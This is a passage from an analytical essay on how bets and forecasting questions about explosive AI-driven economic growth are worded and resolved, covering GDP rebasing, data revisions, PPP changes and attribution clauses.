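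Nigeria had not finished that work when it published the new figures. The National Bureau of Statistics' *A Note on GDP Rebasing / Re-benchmarking Exercise* (2014) explains that the revisions covered only 2010 to 2014, and that revising long historical series is so difficult that few countries do it. The Bureau warned that comparing the new growth rates with earlier ones without adjustment was "likely to be misleading". For a time, any table that joined the two series without adjustment contained a false jump of well over 30% between 2009 and 2010. The World Bank publishes a separate linked GDP series to counteract such breaks, according to the series definition on Trading Economics.

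Specifying real GDP doesn't prevent this error and can make it larger. Nigeria's output in 2010 was less than ₦1 trillion at 1990 prices and ₦54 trillion at 2010 prices. A fifty-fold jump is obvious, but a smaller jump from a change of base year is easier to miss. In 2023 the Bureau of Economic Analysis switched its real GDP figures from 2012 dollars to 2017 dollars, which raised them by roughly 8%. Comparing one quarter in 2012 dollars with the next in 2017 dollars would give an apparent annualised growth rate of about 36%, even if output had not changed.

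A question can avoid these errors by using the growth rate that the statistical office publishes instead of a ratio of two levels. If it needs levels, as a peak-relative question does, the criteria should require a single series with the same base year and method throughout, and state that a change caused by rebasing does not count as growth.

### Figures from different editions

Revisions can move a result across a threshold even without a major change of method. World GDP grew by 14.9% in 1974 according to the September 2024 edition of the World Bank's dollar series, but by 15.6% according to another edition, also in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. Even 50 years later, whether growth that year exceeded a 15% threshold depends on which edition the resolver uses.

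Mixing editions can produce a result that no single edition supports. The 2024 edition puts world GDP at $85.58 trillion in 2020 and $97.53 trillion in 2021, an increase of 14.0%. By June 2026 the World Bank had raised the 2021 figure to $98.78 trillion. Dividing the newer 2021 figure by the older 2020 figure gives an increase of 15.4%, which would pass the threshold. This mistake is easy to make if the question's writer records the starting level when the question opens and the resolver looks up only the final level.

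The nominal GDP market's rules require the first published annual estimate for 2035 but don't specify which estimate to use for 2025. If a revision in the meantime raised the whole series by 3.5%, a resolver who kept the original 2025 figure would count a true increase of 94% as a doubling.

The safest rule is to take both figures from the same edition and name that edition in advance, for example "the World Bank's first annual release after 1 July 2036". An early release settles the question sooner but leaves more room for later revisions, as Ireland's estimates for 2025 showed. Requiring the result to hold in a second release a year later would reduce that risk but delay resolution.

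### Revised purchasing power parities

When statisticians revise PPPs, they change how much each country counts towards world growth. The largest recent example came in December 2007, when the International Comparison Program, a price survey coordinated by the World Bank, published new estimates for 2005. *Global Growth Estimates Trimmed After PPP Revisions* (Elekdag and Lall, 2008) describes the effect on the IMF's figures. China had taken part for the first time, and its prices were higher than earlier estimates had assumed. This meant that its income bought less than previously thought, so the estimate of its 2005 GDP at PPP fell by about 40%, from $8.8 trillion to $5.3 trillion (Congressional Research Service, *How Large is China's Economy?*).

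The IMF reduced its estimate of world growth in 2007 from 5.2% to 4.7% after China's estimated share of world output was revised from 15.8% to 10.9% and India's from 6.4% to 4.6%. Both countries were growing much faster than the world average, so giving them less weight lowered that average, even without a change in China's growth rate. At growth of roughly 11.6%, China contributed about 1.8 percentage points to world growth under the old share and 1.3 under the new one.

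Some observers questioned the new Chinese figures, but Ravallion argued in *Price Levels and Economic Growth* that they made sense because prices in faster-growing economies tend to rise relative to prices elsewhere. If that also held during an AI boom, old PPPs would increasingly overstate the weight of the booming economies, and a later price survey would reduce measured world growth.

The effect would still be small compared with a 15% threshold. World growth is an average of national growth rates, so no set of weights can raise it above the rate of the fastest-growing country. In April 2026 the IMF estimated world growth in 2025 at 3.4% with PPP weights and 2.9% with market exchange rates, also a difference of about half a percentage point.

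Comparing levels across a PPP revision is riskier. If a peak-relative question about China had kept the old $8.8 trillion as the highest earlier level, China would have needed to grow 65% from the new estimate to match it. Real growth could have passed 15% several times over without resolving the question YES. A revision in the other direction would have created a false jump of the same size. For growth at PPP, a question should therefore specify real growth and use one set of PPPs for every year it compares.

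### The 2025 System of National Accounts

Many statistical offices will change their methods within the next few years, which makes these errors more likely. In March 2025, the UN Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), the first new version since 2008 of the international standard for compiling GDP. The target is for all countries to start using it in 2029 or 2030 (Sanchez-Munez, 2026, *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7*). Some will probably be late. At a United Nations meeting, Georgia's delegation warned that countries have "vastly different resource realities".

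The change most likely to raise GDP is the new treatment of data. Suppose a retailer pays analysts $10 million to collect and organise customer records that it will use for several years. The 2008 SNA treats most of that spending as a running cost and does not count the records as output. The 2025 SNA treats the records as an asset, valued at what they cost to make, so measured investment and GDP rise by about $10 million even though the retailer has done nothing differently. ISWGNA, the group of international agencies that oversees the SNA, has outlined a handbook on measuring data as capital.

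The new standard makes AI easier to see in the accounts but adds less to GDP directly, because it treats AI as a kind of software, which already counts as investment. It also sets a standard definition of AI and recommends that countries develop separate indicators for it, according to Dinero's *IMF introduces new economic standards to better measure digital assets*. Crypto assets such as Bitcoin will count toward national wealth but not GDP.

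Nobody yet knows how much GDP will change, though the commentator Klement thought some of the revisions could have large effects. The previous standard gives a rough guide. When the United States adopted that standard's main changes in 2013 and began to count research and development as investment, the level of its GDP rose by 3% to 4%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis revised its figures back to 1929 at the same time, so published growth rates barely changed. If it had revised only the latest quarter, the increase and ordinary growth together would have looked like an annualised growth rate of more than 15%.

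Rich countries will probably revise their past figures again. Countries with fewer statisticians may do so late or only for recent years, as Nigeria did. Questions that count every country are the most likely to be affected. Any question that runs past 2029 should therefore require both figures to follow the same version of the SNA.

### The five wordings and changes of measure

All five test wordings specify real GDP, so a correct reading excludes exchange rates and inflation. The table shows what happens if the writer leaves out "real", or if the resolver compares figures that aren't comparable.

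| Wording | Case | Correct answer | With the error, X = 15 | With the error, X = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | United States, a quarter in 2012 dollars compared with the next in 2017 dollars | NO if output is flat | YES: about 36% | YES |
| Yearly | World in 1973, current dollars | NO: 6.4% | YES: 21.7% | NO |
| Peak | World in 1986, current dollars | NO: 3.2% | YES: 17.9% | NO |
| Any-country | Nigeria in 2013, new series compared with old | NO for Nigeria | YES: 98% | YES |
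| Attributed | Nigeria in 2013, same comparison | NO | NO | NO |

Requiring a new peak excluded every rebound, but it gives no protection here, because a weaker dollar or a wider survey of businesses can raise the measured total to a record, as oil did in Guyana.

The attributed wording excludes Nigeria's jump because AI didn't cause it, but the wording would be less reliable if a rebasing added the output of AI companies. Suppose a country's accounts miss its AI companies for five years, and the statistical office then adds them all at once, raising GDP by 16%. A resolver could correctly conclude that AI produced the additional output and still be wrong to resolve the question YES, because the increase would be only about 3% a year if spread over the five years in which the companies grew.

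## Bets on explosive growth that do not ask what caused it

People who disagree about AI have bet money on economic growth without requiring that AI cause it. In each of the four bets below, the side that expects dramatic change would win even if a war or some other technology produced the required growth. The terms do exclude ordinary recoveries, because three of the bets measure growth from the highest earlier level and the fourth compares output with a fixed year.

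| Bet | Stakes | Break-even chance | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett–Sanders | Barnett risks $1,000 to win $4,000 | 20% | world real output or primary energy use above 130% of its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 |
| Caplan–Barnett | Barnett risks $500 to win $2,000 | 20% | world real output above 130% of its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 |
| Caplan–Karnofsky | Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000 | 16.7% | world real output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | end of 2044 |
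| 2026 bet on the US | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen risk $60,000 to win $240,000 | 20% | US real GDP per head at least 15% above its previous peak | end of 2033 |

The break-even chance, at which neither side expects to gain, is the smaller stake divided by the total staked. Someone who takes the fast-growth side at 4:1 should think the chance is above 20%, and the opponent should think it is lower, but the odds don't show how far apart their estimates are.

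### World growth of 30% by 2043

Matthew Barnett made the first two bets in the summer of 2023, and Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both. Barnett made the earlier one with Ted Sanders, who thought there was very little chance that AI would speed up growth this much by 2043. Barnett wins that bet if either its output condition or its energy condition is met. The energy condition uses primary energy, which is energy as it comes from nature, before refineries and power stations convert it.

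Barnett had already used both conditions that May as part of a definition of transformative AI in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. Barnett included energy in case AI transformed the world without GDP statistics reflecting it. The definition had a third condition that the bet lacks, fewer than one billion humans left alive. None of the three mentions AI, so under a literal reading, a nuclear war that killed almost everyone would meet the definition.

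The two men disagreed much more than odds of 4:1 suggest. Barnett gave a 47% chance that at least one of the three conditions would be met before 2043. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reached its figure by multiplying the probabilities of many necessary steps. It defined transformative AGI strictly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Sanders also objected that the first AGI might be expensive and uneven, and might need years or decades of improvement before output or energy use could jump by 30%.

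If these probabilities applied exactly to the bet, both men would expect to profit. Barnett's expected gain would be 0.47 × $4,000 − 0.53 × $1,000 = $1,350, and Sanders', at a probability of 1%, would be about $950.

The actual payments will be larger, because both bets are denominated in American shares bought in July 2023. Caplan's reason was that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right. Using shares also changes the odds. If shares were worth three times as much after an AI boom as they would be without one, Barnett would be risking $1 for every $12 of possible winnings, and the break-even chance in dollars would fall from 20% to about 8%. The 2026 bettors index their stakes to consumer prices instead, which keeps the odds at 4:1 in purchasing power.

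Caplan took the same side as Sanders a few weeks later, at the same odds but without the energy condition. Barnett argued that a workforce of AI systems could expand very quickly, because factories can produce computing hardware much faster than people can raise children, and software is cheap to copy. Caplan replied that any technology runs into hundreds of bottlenecks, of which the political ones are the worst, and asked how world output could more than double in a year when a building permit can take a decade. But Barnett needs a rise of only 30% to win the bet.

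Outside forecasts differ on who has the better side of the bet. On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, 37 forecasters gave Caplan an 84% chance, which leaves Barnett with 16%, slightly below what he needs to break even. A version of Barnett's play-money Manifold market *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* with the same threshold and deadline as the bet stood at 45%. Barnett should expect to lose about $100 if his chance is 16% and to gain about $625 if it is 45%.

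### Four times the output, or half

Holden Karnofsky expected AI to change the world economy dramatically but was unsure whether the change would be good or bad. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Their bet therefore covers both a boom and a collapse. Karnofsky wins if world real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it.

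Quadrupling output in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2% a year (4^(1/20) = 1.072). If growth stayed at 3% until 2034, it would have to average 11.5% over the following decade. Karnofsky could therefore win without a year of 15% growth. But one year of 30% growth and 19 years of 3% would leave output at only 2.3 times its 2024 level, so Barnett would win and Karnofsky would lose.

A rebound cannot meet the upper condition, and a fall to half the 2024 level would meet the lower condition before any recovery.

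Caplan, one of the bettors, decides the outcome. The standard favours Karnofsky, who wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output passed one of the limits. Caplan must also judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". In the terms' example, AI systems build large amounts of equipment in space. Official statistics might exclude this equipment because no human buys or sells it, but Caplan would count it.

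This discretion also lets Caplan ignore a false jump from rebasing or a change in exchange rates, but not a real change caused by something other than AI. Karnofsky meant the bet to capture the idea that "Stuff is going to get extremely crazy (due to AI)", but "due to AI" appears only in the explanation of the bet, not in its conditions.

Caplan named three people, in order, who would adjudicate if either bettor died or became incapacitated. They would declare a winner, but no money would change hands. This provision matters more here than in most bets because a disaster that halved world output could easily kill one of the bettors.

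### How the 2026 bettors excluded a rebound

One online argument about AI forecasts shows how people betting on growth can come to measure it from the previous peak. A sceptic challenged a blogger who expected very rapid AI progress to bet money on it. The blogger offered to bet that the US would have at least one year of 10% growth in the next 15. Another participant objected that a recession followed by a recovery could produce such a year, and suggested betting on average growth over ten years. Someone else agreed that the bet should withstand "COVID + rebound" and proposed measuring growth from the previous all-time high.

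The ten-year average would also have excluded a rebound, because it counts the fall as well as the recovery, but it dilutes a real acceleration. Nine years of 2% growth and one of 30% average only 4.5%, below the 5% that the participants were discussing. Measuring from the peak excludes the rebound but still captures the explosive year, and it can settle the bet as soon as that year's figures appear.

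The 2026 bettors reached the same solution within two days. On 14 August, Benjamin Moll posted a proposal for a bet on the social network X, and William MacAskill replied with terms the same day. The next day, Moll added a clause to exclude recession rebounds. Under the final terms, recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the fast-growth side wins if real GDP per head in some quarter is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter up to one year earlier.

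The one-year gap is necessary because the bet uses quarterly data. In a steady boom every quarter sets a new peak, so if the bettors compared each quarter with the highest earlier one, output per head would have to jump 15% in three months, an annualised rate of 75%. An economy growing by 30% a year would never qualify. With the gap, four consecutive quarters of 3.6% growth are enough. The clause also guarantees that growth over the latest year is at least 15%, because output a year earlier cannot have been higher than the peak.

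Without the clause, a slightly deeper slump during the pandemic could have decided a bet like this one. In the second quarter of 2021, American GDP was 12.4% higher than a year earlier but only about 2% above its peak at the end of 2019 (0.909 × 1.124 = 1.022). If output had fallen by 11.2% in the slump instead of 9.1% and still reached the same level in 2021, year-on-year growth would have been about 15%.

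Using quarters makes the bet a little easier for the fast-growth side to win than it would be under the peak wording, which compares calendar years. Suppose output per head is flat at 100 until the middle of one year, rises by 3.6% a quarter for four quarters to 115, and then stops rising. The fast-growth side wins, but average output per head is only 11% higher in the second calendar year than in the first. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) describes the bet as one that growth will stay below 15% "in every year through 2033", which is true only if a year can start in any quarter.

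Even so, 15% is a high threshold. GDP growth only just reaches it in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030 (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*). If the population grew by 0.5% in that year, output per head would rise by 14.4%, and the fast-growth side would narrowly lose the bet unless growth accelerated further by 2033. The median American in the paper's survey gave answers consistent with a much milder scenario, in which AI raises GDP by 8% by 2030.

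### The other clauses

MacAskill proposed that the population count should include only human beings. This protects the fast-growth side if official statistics start to count AI systems as part of the population. Suppose AI raised output by 30%, and counting AI systems raised the recorded population by 20%. Output per recorded head would rise by only 8.3% (1.3 ÷ 1.2 = 1.083), and the fast-growth side could lose the bet even though the boom it predicted was happening.

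The bet normally settles as soon as a Bureau of Economic Analysis release shows a qualifying quarter. If the release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the Bureau's third estimate for that quarter. This half-point margin would easily have covered the revision between those estimates for the third quarter of 2020, which was less than a tenth of a percentage point before annualising. Revisions could be larger if AI were changing the economy quickly.

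Later revisions do not reopen a settled bet, which gives the fast-growth side a small advantage before the deadline. If a first estimate shows 15.7%, that side wins immediately and keeps the money even if the third estimate is 14.8%. If a first estimate shows 14.2%, the bet stays open, and a later release can still show a qualifying quarter. The advantage ends with the last quarter of 2033. If no quarter has qualified when the Bureau publishes its first growth estimate for that quarter in early 2034, the other side wins, unless the estimate is a close call.

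An arbiter settles the bet if the result is disputed or ambiguous, for instance because the Bureau has abandoned the series. The arbiter might also be needed if a government shutdown left a close quarter without a third estimate. The parties have not chosen an arbiter, and agreeing on one may be harder after a dispute has begun, when each side can guess whom a candidate would favour. Caplan and Karnofsky avoided this problem by naming their judges at the start.

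The terms compare output with the highest level "recorded" in an earlier quarter, which could mean either the figure published at the time or the figure in the latest release. The two would differ by several per cent if the Bureau had changed its base year in between. The bettors evidently expected such a change, since the terms describe the series as "currently" in 2017 dollars. The sensible reading is therefore to take both figures from the same release.

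The bettors haven't put the money aside and are relying on one another's reputations. The bet consists of three separate wagers. Andrew Ho faces both Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, and would owe $200,000 of the $240,000. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or related risks.

### Ways to win without AI

Moll's clause excludes growth that returns an economy to its old peak, but not growth that makes up for what the economy missed while it was below that peak. Suppose output per head would normally grow by 2% a year but stagnates for seven years while technology continues to improve. If the economy then caught up with its old trend in a single year, output per head would be about 15% above its earlier peak. If world output normally grows by 3% a year, nine lost years would make a 30% jump possible.

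Something similar happened in the United States during the Second World War. In 1940, after a decade of depression, output per head was only about a tenth above its 1929 level, and roughly one worker in seven was unemployed. Mobilisation then raised real GDP by 17% to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943. The population grew by little more than 1% a year, so output per head rose by more than 15% annually and reached a new peak each year. The official quarterly series does not go back that far, but on the annual figures the fast-growth side would have won this bet in all three years.

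A repeat before 2034 is unlikely. The US in 2026 has far fewer idle workers and factories than it had in 1940, and the bet does not leave enough time for another lost decade followed by a boom. Still, the war is the most serious counterexample to the idea that only AI could produce such growth in a large, rich country, and measuring from the peak does not exclude it.

A bet on output per person also depends on the size of the population. If the population fell by 13% and output stayed the same, output per person would rise by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15). In the United States, that would mean losing about 45 million people to death or departure within roughly a year, with no loss of production.

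Production would almost certainly fall too. In one of their models, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that output depends on labour to the power 0.7 and capital to the power 0.3. If the population and workforce both fell by 13% and all the buildings and machines survived, output would fall by about 9%, and output per head would rise by only 4%. On the same assumptions, a 15% rise in output per head would require a population loss of about 37%. A disease that killed mainly retired people would reduce production less, but it would still disrupt work and spending, as the much milder pandemic of 2020 did.

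Barnett could also win through his energy condition, which doesn't depend on output. Cheap fusion power or a rush to build solar farms could raise energy use without AI, but probably not by 30% in one year. World energy use normally grows by 1% to 3% a year, and an extra 30% would be more than China, the largest consumer, uses now. Power plants take years to build, and people would also need new vehicles, furnaces and factories to use the energy. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* gave a median date of 2082, but their range began in 2040, so they did not rule out Barnett winning this way.

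A change in accounting might be a quicker way to reach 130%. Statisticians can count a solar farm's contribution as the electricity it produces, or as the fuel a conventional power station would have burned to produce the same amount, which is about 2.5 times as much. If solar and wind supplied 20 of every 100 units under the first method, switching to the second would raise the total to 80 + 20 × 2.5 = 130. Their present share is far smaller but growing.

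Karnofsky's lower condition is the easiest of these to meet without AI. A large nuclear war, or a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19, might halve world output. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, but even a small annual risk matters over 20 years. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 2%, an eighth of the 16.7% Karnofsky needs to break even, and 0.5% a year adds up to almost 10%. One reader of Caplan's announcement put Karnofsky's chances at around 10% and attributed much of that to the possibility of a war that might have little to do with AI.

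The upper condition looks much safer. Even 20 years of 5% annual growth, roughly the pace of the world economy's best post-war decades, would raise output to only 2.65 times its starting level.

### Should the cause matter?

The main reason to leave the cause out of a bet is that such growth is rare. Davidson described a long record of steady growth in the leading economies, and Karnofsky believes the equivalent bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. If almost nothing besides AI can reach the threshold, a clause about AI would rarely change the result. The most likely exception is a rebound, which a writer can deal with by measuring growth from the peak before the fall.

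Omitting the cause also makes the bets easier to settle. The 2026 bettors wanted a bet that settles on the day of a data release. With an attribution clause, a loser who accepts the Bureau's figures could still contest the result. By the 2030s, AI will probably have some part in designing power plants, running factories and conducting research, and deciding how much of the growth it caused could take years.

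Moll and Ho had good reason to ask for an attribution clause, because they would lose money if something other than AI caused the growth. They obtained protection against rebounds but no attribution clause. They may have judged the remaining risk too small to be worth a dispute, or they may not have thought of wartime mobilisation. With $240,000 at stake, the first explanation seems more likely.

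Leaving out the cause hardly matters for Caplan, even in principle. The bottlenecks in Caplan's argument, such as slow permits and political obstruction, would hold back fusion power or new medicines just as they would AI. If another technology raised world output by 30% in a year, that argument would be wrong, and it would be fair for Caplan to pay. Barnett's argument is specifically about AI workers, so Barnett could win the bet even if that argument were wrong.

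The argument from rarity is also weaker for people who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that something else will meet the condition. If AI has a 47% chance of doing so, other causes make up about 1% of the total probability. If AI has only a 1% chance, they make up a third. Sanders, whose estimate for transformative AGI was below 1%, should therefore care much more than Barnett about a clause specifying what caused the growth.

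After a nuclear war or a national mobilisation, people could usually tell that AI had not caused the growth, whoever won the bet. But that doesn't help someone who reads the 16.7% in Karnofsky's bet in advance as a probability about AI. Booms caused by new technologies would be harder to classify even afterwards. If fusion power caused a boom in 2040 and AI systems had helped to design the reactors, the bettors might disagree about whether AI was the cause. With an attribution clause, they would have the same disagreement about whether the clause applied.

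A win for the sceptics could also be misread. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* called the 2026 bet a genuine and important disagreement and sided with Moll. But the two sides disagree about growth, not about how capable AI will become. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They expect economic obstacles to keep growth well below 10% over the next 10 to 15 years, and they suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline. If growth rose to 4.7%, mainly because of AI, output would double in 15 years and Moll would still win the bet.

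## Questions that require AI to be the cause

An attribution clause requires AI to have caused the growth. In principle, it excludes growth from wars, oil fields and relocated patents without listing them, but someone still has to decide what the cause was. Some question writers decide this themselves or leave it to outside economists or an appointed panel. Others avoid the decision by requiring the growth to come after AI or by asking what growth would be if AI reached a given level.

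A requirement that AI be the cause has to appear in the resolution criteria to bind the resolver. The Manifold market on doubling US nominal GDP mentions AI as a cause in its title and background section but not in its criteria, so its resolver doesn't have to check whether AI caused the doubling.

### The author's opinion

Matthew Barnett's Manifold market *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* is about which country will first have transformative growth from AI. A country qualifies if its real GDP grows at an annualised rate of more than 30% for at least one quarter. The growth must also be "clearly linked" to the development or use of AI in that country, and Barnett decides whether it is.

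US growth passed 30% in the third quarter of 2020, and Ireland's did so in the second quarter of 2026. The 30% threshold therefore excludes very few non-AI events, and Barnett has to use his judgement to rule out the rest.

The American quarter is an easy case, but a quarter with several causes would be harder. Suppose output rises by 8% in three months, or 36% annualised. Seven of the eight points come from ports reopening after a war, and one comes from new AI data centres. The growth is clearly linked to AI, yet few people would call it an AI revolution. Requiring a link to AI is weaker than requiring AI to be the cause, and the criteria don't specify how much of the growth AI has to explain.

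The requirement that the AI be in the same country would let Barnett exclude a jump in Irish GDP that happened only because an AI company had moved the rights to its models there, a problem most attribution clauses don't address. But it might also exclude a country that grew by making chips for foreign AI companies, even though that growth would come from AI too.

Leaving the decision to one person is quick and allows common sense in unforeseen cases. But traders have to predict that person's opinion as well as the economy, and this market runs until 2070. Its criteria name no successor to Barnett, unlike the terms of Caplan's bet with Karnofsky. A trader commenting on Manifold's *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line* mentioned another Manifold market, about AGI, whose creator had deleted their account, leaving the site's moderators to decide what counts as AGI.

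Wrongly accepting a country would also be permanent, because the market resolves to the first country that qualifies. If Barnett mistook a rebound in Singapore for an AI boom, a real AI boom in the US a year later would not change the result. Waiting is safer in doubtful cases, because a country whose AI-driven growth was wrongly rejected would probably qualify again soon.

### The judgement of outside economists

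Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* covers countries with more than two million people and a Human Development Index above 0.80. Its notes for the resolver, labelled as AI-generated, recommend waiting for GDP data and for an analysis of the cause from the OECD, the IMF, the World Bank or "economic consensus".

The market's text suggests that the analysis would be a formality. The background says that developed nations have never achieved growth of 20% to 30%, and the notes call it "implausible that anything other than AI could increase GDP this much". Ireland contradicts both statements. It passes the market's filters, and its GDP grew by about 25% in 2015 because companies had moved assets there. The Irish figures had been public for about nine years when the market opened.

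Kuwait could provide another counterexample before the market's deadline. It passes both filters, and the IMF expects its economy to rebound by 17.1% in 2027. A full recovery would require 20.0% growth, so a somewhat faster reopening of the Strait of Hormuz could bring Kuwait to the threshold without AI.

The second statement could lead to a wrong resolution if economists disagreed. A resolver who believed that only AI could produce 20% growth could infer the cause from the growth itself, and the attribution clause would have no effect. That reasoning gives a false positive for Ireland in 2015.

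The criteria also don't specify whether GDP is real or nominal. Argentina passes both filters, and inflation roughly tripled its nominal GDP in 2024. The attribution clause helps rule this case out, since no serious analyst would credit AI with that increase.

Outside economists can identify causes like these fairly quickly. The OECD explained Ireland's growth within months of the figures' publication. Estimating how much AI contributed is harder. In a Clark Center poll of prominent economists, Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute said that economists had a hard time assessing even the internet's effect on productivity. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford pointed out that growth had slowed over the previous 20 years despite the internet. The internet's effect was small enough to be hidden by ordinary fluctuations. AI-driven growth of 20% would be obvious, but economists might still disagree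 for years about whether AI had contributed 8 percentage points of it or 18.

If they disagree about the cause, the notes suggest leaving the market unresolved and alerting the moderators. This affects the price long before any dispute. Suppose there is a 10% chance of growth that everyone credits to AI, a 10% chance of growth with a disputed cause, and an 80% chance of neither. If the moderators would cancel a disputed market and return the stakes, the correct price is 10 ÷ 90, or 11%. Reading that 11% as the chance of AI-driven growth ignores the disputed cases, and AI really was the cause in some of them.

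The Manifold market on a visible break in trend also relies on economists but has no numerical threshold. It requires a break in American GDP, GDP per head, unemployment or productivity that is clearly larger than ordinary year-to-year variation and that "most economists attribute directly" to AI. The market's creator judges what most economists think.

The creator made two useful rulings in response to traders' questions. The first was that a recession after an AI bubble burst would not count, because it would be an effect of the AI industry and not a direct effect of AI. The second was that if AI explained only a small part of the break, that part would count if it would have been visible on its own. Few attribution clauses address partial causes.

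Waiting for a consensus protects against false positives but makes false negatives more likely. One trader noted that economic statistics take months to collect and revise, and that economists then need time to agree on a cause. The trader concluded that the break would have to begin by about the middle of 2027 to count. The market could resolve NO even if an AI boom began that December.

### An appointed panel

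A panel gives the decision to named experts instead of relying on a vague consensus. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular survey, LEAP, in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects AI forecasts from several hundred experts. None of the questions in the survey's first three rounds was about GDP growth, but some required a judgement about what AI had caused.

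One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous maths problems each with a $1 million prize. To decide whether the help was substantial, the institute would consult five mathematicians specialising in the problem's field. A majority would have to agree that AI's part of the solution was original and important, and that it "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

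Another question was about sales of drugs that AI had helped discover. The institute's staff would first check the companies' accounts of how they found each drug. If the staff couldn't decide confidently, they would consult at least five experts from outside LEAP. Outsiders matter because forecasters who judged their own questions would have an interest in the answer.

The same method could work for growth, with five economists voting on whether a country's growth would have passed 30% without AI. If each economist had a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority would be right 84% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the economists would probably use the same data and similar models and make the same mistakes.

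They would also have a harder task than the mathematicians, who can read a proof, see which steps came from AI and consider whether a person would have found them. GDP growth results from many millions of decisions, and nobody can observe what it would have been without AI.

A panel can instead choose the evidence. LEAP's question about the share of American work hours that use generative AI resolves using a later edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study that a panel selects. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* uses the same question. A growth question could likewise depend on a published estimate of AI's contribution to growth. But if several estimates had already appeared when the panel chose one, its choice would often determine how the question resolved.

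Voting doesn't help if people disagree about what the question means. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools from their analysis because, even after extensive checking, forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. The condition "could not have been produced without the AI" might seem clear for a proof, but economists could easily interpret it in different ways for a year of economic growth.

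### Growth that comes after AI

Barnett also wrote the Metaculus question about whether world GDP will grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. As the title is worded, the growth has to come after human-level AI, but nobody has to show that AI caused it.

A rebound during those 15 years would count. If human-level AI arrived in 2035 and a war in 2042 destroyed a quarter of world output, a full recovery in 2043 would mean growth of 33%. The question would resolve YES even if AI had nothing to do with the recovery.

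This should affect the forecast very little. Even if such a rebound had a 0.1% chance each year, the chance over 15 years would be only 1.5%, compared with the 58% that Metaculus forecasters give the question as a whole. The risk could be higher if human-level AI made disasters more likely. If AI systems caused a collapse and people then restored production without them, the recovery would resolve the question YES even though AI had not caused the growth.

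False negatives are a larger problem, because AI could speed up growth before it reaches human level. In one set of forecasts on the Metaculus question about the gap between AGI and fast growth, the lower quartile put fast growth 1.9 years before AGI, so forecasters gave more than a one-in-four chance that growth would come first. Such a boom would not count toward the question about human-level AI unless another year of 30% growth followed.

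Relying on the order of events also shifts the dispute from what caused growth to when AI arrived. Manifold's *Within how many years after AGI has been achieved* measures how long US nominal GDP takes to double after a widely recognised declaration that an AI system has achieved AGI or passed the Turing test. Some people would argue that AI has already passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

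The market then measures growth from the first full calendar year after the declaration. If the declaration came in 2030, the starting level would be GDP in 2031. If GDP grew by 30% in both 2030 and 2031, it would already have risen by 69% before the measurement period began.

A shorter period leaves less time for an unrelated boom. In *What will US GDP growth be*, Pfau asks about growth one year after AI becomes competent at programming, measured from the following quarter. But a year may be too short for companies to adopt the technology, so slow growth would be weak evidence that AI doesn't matter.

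### Forecasts that assume a level of AI progress

Forecasters can also assume a level of AI progress and estimate the growth that would accompany it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for an unconditional forecast of American GDP growth, reflecting everything the forecaster expected to happen, and for forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Each forecaster also gave the probability of each scenario.

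The separate answers show why people disagree, which a single question about growth could not. For example, two forecasters might both expect 3% growth, one because they think rapid AI progress is unlikely and the other because they think even very capable AI is unlikely to change the economy much.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. In the rapid scenario, for instance, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. Karger and colleagues told forecasters that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might still delay its use. The questions would be partly circular if the scenarios assumed that AI had already transformed the economy.

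If a forecaster expects 5% growth with rapid AI progress and 2% with slow progress, the three-point gap may not measure what AI adds, because the worlds in which AI advances quickly may differ in other ways. Suppose AI has no effect on growth, and there is a 20% chance of a major war. In peacetime the economy grows by 2%, and there is a 50% chance of rapid AI progress. In wartime the economy shrinks by 3%, and AI progress is never rapid. Expected growth is then 2% with rapid progress and 0.3% without it, a gap of 1.7 points that comes entirely from the war.

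Rebounds are less likely to trigger the study's GDP questions because the questions use average growth over five years. A slump and a full recovery within the five years cancel out, but if the slump came just before the period, the recovery would still raise the average.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a LEAP survey from June and July 2026. The median expert saw a one-in-ten chance that the advanced economies will grow by at least 10% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. That probability includes growth from other causes, so estimating AI's part would require the same expert's probability for a world with slow progress.

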